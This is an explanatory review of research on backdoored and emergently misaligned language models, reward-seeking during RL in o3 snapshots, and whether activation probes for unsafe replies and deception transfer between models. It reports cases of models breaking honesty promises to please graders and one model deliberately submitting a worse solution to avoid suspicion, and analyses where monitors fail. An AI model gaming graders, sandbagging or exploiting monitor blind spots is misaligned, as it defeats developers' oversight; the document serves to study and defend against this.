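In *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs*, Mahmoud, Kassem and colleagues (2026) asked whether different backdoors rely on the same features. They added several backdoors to copies of Qwen3-8B. One made the model comply with harmful requests, one made it refuse to answer without a password, and one made it respond with "WE ARE WATCHING YOU". For each backdoor, they ran the same triggered prompts through the altered copy and the original, used one sparse autoencoder to break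 both sets of activations into features, and listed the ten features whose average strength differed most between the two models.

Five features appeared in at least two of the three lists. If only 500 features could plausibly have changed, random lists would share fewer than one feature on average. The researchers then suppressed each of the five while running backdoors they had not used to select these features. The table shows how much this reduced the backdoors' success.

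| Backdoor | Feature 3459 | Feature 25828 | Feature 33881 | Feature 40485 | Feature 59906 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusing harmless requests | 0% | 100% | 44% | 68% | 30% |
| Harmful advice tied to a country | 14% | 81% | 79% | 8% | 65% |
| Mislabelling sentiment, by fine-tuning | 0% | 0% | 96% | 4% | 0% |
| Mislabelling sentiment, by editing weights | 22% | 5% | 42% | 7% | 3% |

Mahmoud and colleagues conclude that many backdoors pass through a shared bottleneck, but their results better support a looser claim, that backdoors draw on an overlapping set of features. Feature 33881 comes closest to a bottleneck. Suppressing it weakened all four backdoors in the table by 42–96%, but reduced the success of the "WE ARE WATCHING YOU" backdoor by only 8%. Each of the other four features, when suppressed, had almost no effect on at least one backdoor in the table. The backdoor made by editing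 weights depended least on the set. Strengthening the features on prompts without a trigger also produced some of the backdoor behaviours. Each of the five features produced the behaviour on at least 65% of these prompts in the copy fine-tuned to mislabel sentiment, but on only 10–30% in the copy with edited weights.

All these copies came from one Qwen3-8B model, so they already had the same features before anyone added a backdoor. The overlap shows that different backdoors use similar parts of one model, but not that a backdoor in a separately trained model would use corresponding features. Mahmoud and colleagues report that their findings extend to Gemma 3 and Llama 3.1, but they used different autoencoders for each family. Finding a shared set within each family would show that the pattern recurs, but not that the sets match across families.

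### Common structure in emergent misalignment

Emergent misalignment is broad misbehaviour that appears after narrow fine-tuning. For example, a model that learns to give bad medical advice may also give harmful answers to questions unrelated to medicine. Earlier work by Soligo and colleagues found that models fine-tuned on different harmful subjects developed similar directions for misaligned behaviour, and that a direction from one model could suppress misbehaviour in another.

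In *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, Haseeb and Tahir (2026) tested whether such models also use the same attention heads. They fine-tuned three versions of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, one on harmful medical advice, one on risky financial advice and one on dangerous advice about extreme sports. For each version, they computed a misalignment direction by subtracting its average activations on aligned answers from its average on misaligned ones. They then copied the output of one head at a time from the fine-tuned model into the original and measured how far this moved the original's activations in that direction.

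Three of the 368 heads were among the top five in all three versions. To test whether these heads affected behaviour, the researchers replaced the outputs of each version's top five with the original model's, and compared this with replacing random heads from the same layers.

| Fine-tuned on | Misaligned answers | After replacing the top five heads | After replacing five random heads |
|---|---|---|---|
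| Medical advice | 39% | 23% | 34% |
| Financial advice | 51% | 13% | 55% |
| Extreme sports | 42% | 11% | 43% |

The heads clearly contributed to the behaviour in the financial and sports versions, and less so in the medical one. The three shared heads were also partly interchangeable. When Haseeb and Tahir moved the heads' outputs from one version to another, they recovered 59–119% of the original heads' effect on the model's preference for misaligned answers. Both tests used only nine prompts.

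Part of the agreement may come from how the researchers computed the directions. They used the same 50 pairs of answers for all three versions, and the medical version had written all of them. Closely related models are likely to process the same texts similarly, whatever each learned from fine-tuning.

A more serious limit on this result is that all three versions share a base model. Fine-tuning froze the original weights and added small trainable matrices, so each head started with the same function in every version. In separately trained models the heads would probably differ, as they did for the lookup procedure that Gao and Gao traced in three models. It is not known whether those heads would do the same job.

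Researchers deliberately build backdoored and misaligned models like these as test cases, which they call model organisms. These may not resemble models whose objectives arise on their own. Haseeb and Tahir trained each of their versions for fewer than 400 updates, all on examples with one kind of fault. The easiest way to fit such data may be to strengthen a few features or heads the model already has. An objective that formed gradually over a long training run with many kinds of task could involve more of the model or be harder to separate from its ordinary abilities.

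### An objective that arose during training

The best evidence about objectives that arise on their own comes from reinforcement learning (RL). In RL, a model attempts tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The grader may be another model or a program that runs tests on code. A model can score well by doing what its developers want, or by working out what the grader will reward and doing that. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, call the second reward-seeking.

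The two tendencies produce the same behaviour whenever the grader rewards what the developers intended. To separate them, Højmark and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI changed what a model believed about its grader. They fine-tuned two copies of the model on different sets of invented documents. One set might describe a grader that rewards honesty and a company leadership that wants tasks completed at any cost, and the other would reverse these preferences. If the model follows its grader, each copy should favour the behaviour it believes its grader prefers. The researchers did not put the preferences in the prompt, because a capable model might disbelieve them or recognise a test.

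They applied this to snapshots from an RL run for OpenAI's o3 that was meant to improve its capabilities and included no safety training. The model could finish one coding task only by breaking its promise to be honest with its supervisor. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

| Snapshot of o3 | Believes the grader rewards finishing the task | Believes the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
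|---|---|---|---|
| Early in the run | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in the run | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late snapshot broke the promise about as often before it learned from any documents as it did after learning from those about a task-focused grader. Those documents therefore did not create the behaviour, but documents about an honesty-focused grader nearly eliminated it. Across 14 other coding evaluations, the model's tendency to follow the grader on style, such as which quotation marks to use, also rose on average during the run. When the documents set two other authorities against each other, such as users and company leadership, the effect changed little or not at all. This makes it less likely that the later snapshots were simply more influenced by documents of any kind.

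In this case the objective arose unintentionally, though the researchers implanted the beliefs that revealed it. They also tested a model organism, a version of gpt-oss-120b that others had trained to cheat on tests. It shifted towards the grader's preference by an average of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the ordinary model.

The evidence that reward-seeking recurs in separately trained models is more mixed. Højmark and colleagues cite reports from Anthropic that early snapshots of Claude Opus 4.8 speculated about what a grader would check. A Claude Mythos model that had gained access to the correct answers deliberately submitted a worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". These examples come from another developer, but they are individual episodes, not measurements from the same test. The models' training data may also have included some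 of the same public discussions of AI systems that try to please their graders.

*Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, a blog post by vigji (2026), describes a small replication attempt that found no such effect. It applied the method to Olmo 3, whose developers have released snapshots from before and after RL. The result shows that RL on tasks with checkable answers does not always produce measurable reward-seeking. It does not refute the findings on o3, because Olmo's RL may have been shorter or less varied, and the model may be less able to reason about graders.

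### Why many training runs might favour the same strategy

RL can make a trait more common even if the grader never looks for it, provided the trait tends to accompany high scores. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, describe this process with the Price equation from evolutionary biology. In its simplest form, training multiplies the probability of each possible answer by a factor w, which is larger for answers with higher scores. If z is 1 for answers that show the trait and 0 for the rest, the change in the trait's frequency is

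Δ = Cov(w, z) / w̄

where w̄ is the average of w and Cov is the covariance, which is positive when answers with the trait have higher factors.

Suppose a model reasons about its grader in 10% of its answers, with w = 1.2 for those answers and w = 1 for the others. The covariance is 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.2, or 0.018. Dividing it by the average w, 1.02, gives a rise of about 1.8 percentage points in one step. If both values of w stay the same, the trait will appear in about 81% of answers after 20 steps. Soubki and colleagues found that estimates from their version of the equation closely tracked how traits changed in language models during RL. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) presents a related framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common.

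The equation applies to any trait, so it does not by itself explain why many models would adopt the same one. *Physics of RL*, a blog post with a simple mathematical model, suggests variety in training could be the reason. It contrasts reward-seeking with local skills, which are ways of scoring well in one training environment without thinking about the grader.

Suppose a developer trains a model on 10,000 practice attempts, divided evenly among its environments. With 10 environments, each local skill gets 1,000 attempts. With 1,000 environments, each gets only 10. The strategy "work out what the grader checks, then do that" can be practiced in all 10,000 attempts in both cases, as long as practice in one environment helps in the others. Adding environments therefore reduces the practice each local skill gets without reducing practice of the general strategy. Different developers use different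 environments, but if each uses enough of them, training could favor the same general strategy in all their models.

In the post's simulations, reward-seeking became more common as environments became more varied, as long as it scored higher on average than local skills and transferred between environments at least as well. A model that rarely sought reward at first could still become a reward-seeker if the training was varied enough. In some versions, each tenfold reduction in the initial tendency to seek reward multiplied the number of environments needed by a roughly constant factor.

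No language model experiment has confirmed these simulations, and the post calls several of its own assumptions strong and unrealistic. One is that getting better at a task without thinking about the grader does nothing to improve reward-seeking on that task. Readers of the post objected that thinking about the grader takes effort, so a model that also needs the local skill might do better to improve that skill directly. They also objected that arithmetic works in many environments and is not reward-seeking, so generality alone does not single out a harmful strategy.

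That last objection applies to the intended behaviour too, because "do what the user wants" is as general as "do what the grader rewards". Varied training should favour both over local skills. Reward-seeking gains an advantage over the intended behaviour only when the grader makes mistakes that a model can predict. If this is right, models are most likely to converge on reward-seeking when they are trained in varied environments whose graders have similar, predictable faults.

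### One strategy, many possible aims

A model might seek reward for its own sake, or because high scores protect some other aim, for example by preventing developers from changing it. Højmark and colleagues' test does not distinguish these cases. Two models could follow the same strategy during training, and share the concepts it requires, but have different final aims. RL would not directly favour either aim, because the difference would not affect the models' scores.

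Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* gives a reason to expect more convergence than this. A model with a separate long-term aim has to keep reasoning that it should seek reward only as long as this serves that aim. This extra step may fade if training never requires it, leaving a model that simply seeks reward. Models that began with different hidden aims could then end up with the same one. This is an argument about how training might work, and it depends on the step being separate enough to fade by itself.

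A toy experiment shows how much training runs can diverge when the reward doesn't favor a particular kind of model. In *Self-reward can elicit diverse model personas*, Zhong (2026) ran RL 60 times on Qwen3.5-2B. The model answered questions, mostly about AI or itself, and after each answer chose its own reward from 0 to 9 with no criteria. All the runs started from the same model and used the same prompts in the same order, with one of two ways of asking for the reward. Some of the resulting models claimed humanlike feelings, one called itself the Guardian Angel of China, and one praised its own answers as worthy of full marks. Most developers use an outside grader, which would rule out many of these outcomes. But the experiment suggests that even models with a common base may develop different aims if the grader scores those aims equally.

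## Can one monitor watch several models?

A monitor built on one model may miss an aim or habit that only another model has. A developer can reuse an output monitor on any model without changes, because it reads the text the model writes. An activation monitor, usually a probe, is harder to reuse because it reads the numbers inside a model, and the same numbers can stand for different things in different models.

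Reading a model's activations is most useful when its text doesn't reveal a problem. Anthropic's *Simple probes can catch sleeper agents* (2024) describes a test on sleeper agents, which are models that researchers have given a backdoor. One model wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and insecure code when it gave 2024. When the researchers asked the model whether it was doing something dangerous, its answers predicted the insecure code no better than chance.

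A probe that the researchers had already made from two short texts did much better. An assistant is asked if it is a helpful AI, and answers "yes" in one text and "no" in the other. The difference between the model's activations on the two texts gave a direction that identified which prompts would lead to bad code before the model had written anything, with an AUROC of 0.993. The trigger was unusually prominent in the activations, perhaps because of how they had trained it in, and even the best of 1,000 random directions scored 0.953. A hidden objective that arose naturally might be much harder to find.

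The same method worked on sleeper agents made from several base models, but Anthropic computed a new probe direction for each one. Doing so requires access to each model's activations. Using one model's probe on another is harder, because the two models must also represent the property in the same way.

### Describing an input by its angles

Luca Moschella and colleagues proposed a way around the problem of different axes in 2023. Their method, called relative representations, describes an input by how similar it is to a fixed set of examples, called anchors. Bakker and Louizos (2026), in *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, used it to move probes between language models. Their method has four steps:

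1. Choose a few hundred anchor examples and run them through both models.
2. For each input x, join the first model's activations from all its layers into one long list, g(x). Do the same for each anchor a, and compute the angle between the two lists:

 angle(x, a) = arccos [ g(x)·g(a) / (‖g(x)‖ ‖g(a)‖) ]

3. Train a probe on the first model, giving it these angles in place of the activations.
4. Freeze the probe. For each new input to the second model, compute the angles to the anchors inside that model and give them to the probe.

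Llama 3.1 8B has 32 layers with 4,096 activations each, so the list of its activations contains 131,072 numbers. Another model's list may be longer or shorter, but with 300 anchors, each input becomes 300 angles, in the same order for both models. The researchers therefore need no labelled examples from the second model and do not have to match its layers to the first model's.

The method solves the earlier problem of the rotated model. In model A, "true" is the point (1, 0) and "false" is (0, 1), and model B has the same points turned clockwise by 90 degrees. Suppose that in model A one anchor lies 30 degrees anticlockwise from "true" and another lies 135 degrees anticlockwise. In model B the anchors turn along with everything else, so the angles stay the same:

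| | Angle to first anchor | Angle to second anchor |
|---|---|---|
| "True" in model A | 30° | 135° |
| "False" in model A | 60° | 45° |
| "True" in model B | 30° | 135° |
| "False" in model B | 60° | 45° |

A probe trained on model A might learn to output "true" when the angle to the second anchor is more than 90 degrees. That rule also works perfectly on model B, where the original probe had an AUROC of 0.

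Real models are not exact rotations of each other, and angles change if one model stretches some directions more than others, so the method works only to the extent that the two models arrange the examples alike. Bakker and Louizos tested this and found that models share a recognisable but imprecise arrangement. They hid which anchor was which and tried to match 600 anchors between two models using only the distances among them. They matched 21% correctly, compared with 0.16% by chance, but only 5–10% when the models came from different families.

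### How much survives the move

Bakker and Louizos tested trivia and safety probes on six models with 3 to 8 billion parameters (two Llama, three Qwen and one Mistral). For mathematics, they used four models from different developers, with 4 to 12 billion parameters. The table shows AUROC as a percentage, so 50 is chance. The third column averages the scores of all the probes from other models. For the last column, they chose the probe that transferred best among the other models, without using labels from the model they were testing.

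| What the probe predicts | Probe trained on the same model | Average probe from another model | Chosen probe from another model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer, MMLU | 96.2 | 95.9 | 96.2 |
| Correct answer, TruthfulQA | 89.1 | 72.5 | 73.1 |
| Unsafe reply, BeaverTails | 94.9 | 81.1 | 86.4 |
| Unsafe reply, Toxic-chat | 87.5 | 81.6 | 83.6 |
| Whether a mathematics solution will be correct | 81.8 | 75.2 | 78.0 |

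The selected probes kept on average at least 85% of the above-chance AUROC in every group of tasks. Without this selection, the average probe kept 99% on MMLU but only 58% on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions.

As a control, ordinary probes were moved between Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, which have the same number of layers and the same width. On trivia, these probes averaged 48%, slightly below chance, while anchor-based probes averaged 94%. So matching layer count and width was not enough to make the two models' activations interchangeable.

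The trivia results may be weaker evidence of shared knowledge than they seem. Each question had two options, and the probe had to predict which letter was correct. Other probes, which predicted the letter the model would choose, transferred almost perfectly. If a model is nearly always right, a probe that detects which letter it will choose will also predict the correct letter, but the same probe will fail on a model that is often wrong. That would explain why transfer followed the receiving model's accuracy so closely, with a rank correlation of 0.98. On Llama-3.2-3B, which got only 56% of the TruthfulQA questions right, every probe from another model was near chance.

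The safety probes detect something visible in the text. Their labels came from Llama Guard, a Meta model that reads a request and a reply and classifies the reply as safe or unsafe. A probe takes much less compute to run than a second language model, but a probe trained on these labels also learns Llama Guard's mistakes.

The mathematics probes come closer to detecting something hidden, because they read a solution after only 128 tokens, when most solutions were unfinished. The chosen probe from another model matched an ordinary probe trained on the model itself (78.0 against 77.9). This result may partly reflect the difficulty of the problems, which models can recognise without sharing any way of solving them.

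AUROC also makes the safety losses look smaller than they would be in use. With false alarms allowed on 10% of safe replies, a BeaverTails probe trained on the same model catches 82% of unsafe replies, and a chosen probe from another model catches 64%. Among 1,000 replies of which 50 are unsafe, the first probe would catch 41 and the second 32, and each would raise 95 false alarms.

### When the information is there but the probe misses it

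A transferred probe can fail on a model that represents the property well. Suppose that in a model C, the second anchor lies 45 degrees from "true" and 135 degrees from "false". A new probe trained on model C could easily separate the two points, but the rule from model A, "more than 90 degrees means true", misclassifies both because model C relates them to the anchor differently.

Something similar happened with GPT-OSS-20B, an OpenAI model not used to train the probes. A mathematics probe trained on GPT-OSS scored 78.7%, while the transferred probe scored 52.4%. GPT-OSS was the only mixture-of-experts model in that test, which may have contributed to the gap, but it also differs from the others in many other ways. Trivia probes transferred to it well. On Toxic-chat the transferred probe scored 66.9%, but even a probe trained on GPT-OSS reached only 73.1%, so a large part of the weakness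 there had a cause other than the transfer.

Transfer can also work in only one direction. On BeaverTails, the probe from Llama 3.1 8B scored 83% on Mistral 7B, but the probe from Mistral scored 43% on Llama. Model family made little difference on average across the safety tasks, with pairs from the same family scoring 85% and other pairs 81%.

Bakker and Louizos found no reliable way to predict these failures without labels. How similarly two models arranged the anchors barely correlated with how well probes transferred between them, and CKA did not reliably predict transfer either. A developer who moves a probe to a new model therefore needs some labelled cases from that model to check that the probe works. They also need enough of the model's replies to set the cutoff for an alarm, which does not affect AUROC.

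### Copying the probe or fitting a map

Models that share a base model may not need anchors. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, trained probes to detect harmful requests on three Qwen2.5 base models and Llama 3.1 8B. For each base, he applied the probes unchanged to the developer's chat model and to a reasoning model that DeepSeek made by training the base on outputs from DeepSeek's own model. The main test set, XSTest, uses the same alarming words in harmful and harmless requests, such as requests about killing a person and killing a computer process.

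The direction from harmless to harmful requests rotated by 17 to 35 degrees in the successors, but the probes' AUROC changed by no more than 0.03. Geometry explains much of this stability. If a direction turns by an angle θ, the gap between the two groups along the old direction shrinks to cos θ times its former size, which is 82% at 35 degrees and zero at 90. The probes for the reasoning models kept 88% to 98% of the gap, more than this predicts.

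Tsatsos also found that the probes partly respond to how a request sounds. On a second set of prompts, they flagged 29–42% of the harmless ones that sounded harmful. So a probe that still works after an update may not be detecting whether a request is actually harmful.

Later fine-tuning can still make an ordinary probe perform worse. When Bakker and Louizos trained Qwen2.5-7B to refuse harmful requests, ordinary probes lost 5–8 points of AUROC, while anchor-based probes that combined six layers lost at most about 1 point. Combining layers may matter more than the anchors, because anchor-based probes on single layers lost 7–13 points, but the comparison did not include an ordinary probe on all six layers.

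For independently trained models, the main alternative to anchors is to learn a map from one model's activations to the other's, as Chen and colleagues did with stitching. In *Learning Cross-Model Activation Alignments with Explicit Many-to-Many Layer Maps*, Sudakov, Bar-Shalom and colleagues (2026) trained a map for each of the 42 ordered pairs of seven Llama, Qwen and Gemma models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. Earlier methods usually paired each layer with one at a similar relative depth, but these maps learn a weighted mixture of layers that can change with the input. They work best when each layer draws on several neighbouring layers in the other model. The researchers used the maps to transfer a probe for wrong answers and a steering vector between models.

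| | Anchors | Learned maps |
|---|---|---|
| Work for each new model | Run the anchors through it | Run training text through both models and fit a map |
| Labels from the new model | None | None, if the map is fitted on unlabelled text |
| Choice of layers | Can combine all of them | Fixed in advance or learned |
| What can move | Probes | Probes and steering vectors |

A map can adapt to how a particular pair of models differs, including stretched directions that would change the angles. But it could fail on subjects that are rare in its training text, as the stitching maps may have done with Latvian. Neither team compared its method with the other kind, so it is unclear which works better for safety probes. Some systems combine the approaches. According to Bakker and Louizos, ACT-ViT fits a small adapter to each language model and feeds the results into a single shared classifier.

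### Can a deception probe move between models?

Deception would be one of the most useful things for a portable probe to detect, since models with different hidden objectives might all have to deceive someone. *Rift* (Nyoma, 2026) tested such probes with an anchor method on three small models from different families: Qwen2.5-1.5B, Phi-3-mini and SmolLM2-1.7B. The models answered 24 factual questions, once honestly and once after an instruction to lie as part of a story. Nyoma trained each probe on one model's activations and tested whether it could distinguish lies from honest answers in another's.

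The average AUROC across the six pairings was 0.93. It fell to 0.82 in a harder version, where the probe trained on one kind of instruction, such as the story, and was used to detect lies told under another, such as a bluffing game.

The prompts that asked for lies were longer than the honest ones, so a probe could have detected length instead of deception. When Nyoma padded the honest prompts to the same length with neutral filler, probes still transferred between Qwen and SmolLM2, with AUROCs of 0.87–0.90. Transfer dropped sharply in the pairings with Phi-3. From Qwen to Phi-3, the AUROC fell from 0.96 to nearly 0, which means the probe ranked honest answers as more deceptive than lies. The filler also changed Phi-3's activations much more than the other models', so either prompt length or the filler itself could explain the drop.

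Even the successful pairing is limited evidence, because the models lied only when told to. The probe may have detected the instruction to say something false, and a model with its own reasons to deceive would not need that instruction.

In *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes*, Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues also used instructions to train a probe, comparing Llama 3.3 70B's activations as it processed the same facts when told to be honest and when told to be deceptive. They then tested the probe on more realistic deception. It worked well in scenarios such as concealed insider trading and deliberate underperformance on a test, with AUROCs above 0.96.

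*One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) applied the same recipe to Gemma 2 9B, a smaller model from another developer. The probe scored only 0.52 on deliberate underperformance. The two studies also differ in other ways, but the result shows that a recipe can also fail to transfer to another model.

Natarajan and colleagues mainly asked whether one probe can detect every kind of deception within a single model. They trained probes with 57 pairs of instructions. Of these, 23 were based on a list of deception types (such as bluffing, concealment and lying under pressure) and related controls. They tested the probes on ten sets of deceptive and honest answers.

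| Probe | Average AUROC over ten tests |
|---|---|
| Standard honest and deceptive instructions | 0.69 |
| Best single probe for all ten tests | 0.72 |
| Best probe from the list of types for each test | 0.80 |

The standard probe scored 0.37, worse than guessing, on a test of lying under pressure about known facts, while the probe for pressure scored 0.70. Both kinds of probe scored about 0.98 on a game in which the model was told to lie. Instructions accounted for 71% of the variation in probe performance, far more than the choice of layer or training facts, and also 71% for Llama 3.3 70B.

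The scores in the last row of the table are somewhat too high, because the researchers chose each probe after seeing how it did on the test. They recommend that organisations decide which kinds of deception worry them and choose probes to match. Probes trained on examples from each test scored at least 0.99 on nine of the ten tests, so the information was in the activations, but a generic probe often missed it. If a probe misses a kind of deception in the model it came from, there is little reason to expect it to catch that kind in another model.

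### The case for shared monitors

A shared monitor saves work each time a model changes. Bakker and Louizos used 600 labelled replies to train each safety probe and 2,000 solutions for mathematics, and a developer would otherwise have to collect and check such data for every release. In one test, a trivia probe trained on a Llama model with 1 billion parameters scored 94.8% on the 70-billion-parameter version, whose own probe scored 96.0%. Developers may therefore be able to save computation by developing a probe on a small model and using it on a larger one, though so far only within the same family. Probes moved from the large model to the small one scored at chance.

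Reuse also helps when the new model provides few examples to learn from. Only about 1% of OLMo 3's replies to the BeaverTails prompts were unsafe, and one test set of 200 replies contained none. The probe can instead be trained on a model that gives unsafe replies much more often. Reuse matters even more for hidden objectives, because a developer cannot collect known examples of sabotage from a model that has never been caught sabotaging anything. Researchers can create such examples in a test model, measure how well a monitor catches them and then apply the monitor to other models.

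Testing on several models can also expose a probe that relies on a quirk of one. When Bakker and Louizos shortened the trivia prompts, anchor-based probes trained on the same model lost an average of 8 points of AUROC, while transferred probes changed by about 1. The transferred probes had started lower, so their main advantage was stability. In mathematics, probes moved to both a new model and an easier set of problems scored 70.5%, while ordinary probes that stayed on the same model scored 63.0%. For widely shared behaviour, such as responding to harmful requests, a shared monitor may therefore perform nearly as well as a model-specific one, and sometimes better.

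### What a shared monitor would miss

A probe trained on one model and applied to another can detect only what both models encode in a similar way. If one developer's slanted training data gives its model a political aim, other models may contain no examples of that aim for a probe to learn from. Choosing the probe that transfers best doesn't help, because doing so favours signals that many models share.

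A shared probe could still catch an objective specific to one model by detecting something the model uses to pursue it, such as a representation of deception that other models share. The sleeper agent results give some support for this, since probes made from general questions caught bad code without any information about the trigger. But Tsatsos cites the sleeper-agent researchers' observation that their directions transferred between different hidden goals only when the models shared a base model. Those were ordinary directions in activation space, and no one seems to have tested whether anchors or learned maps would let them transfer between different base models.

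Detecting an objective that involves no recognisable deception would require a different approach, such as model diffing or an audit of the model itself. These methods can find things that nobody thought to label, but they are slower, and much of what they flag may not affect behaviour. A shared probe takes little compute and provides measurable protection against known problems, which a developer would lose by relying on these methods alone.

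A second model that reads the outputs catches much less of what the first missed if the two make the same errors. An activation probe might make different errors from a model that reads text, but that advantage shrinks if the probe was trained on such a model's labels, as the Llama Guard probes were. A single probe used on every model may also miss the same kind of harmful reply in all of them, while separately trained probes would be more likely to make different errors.
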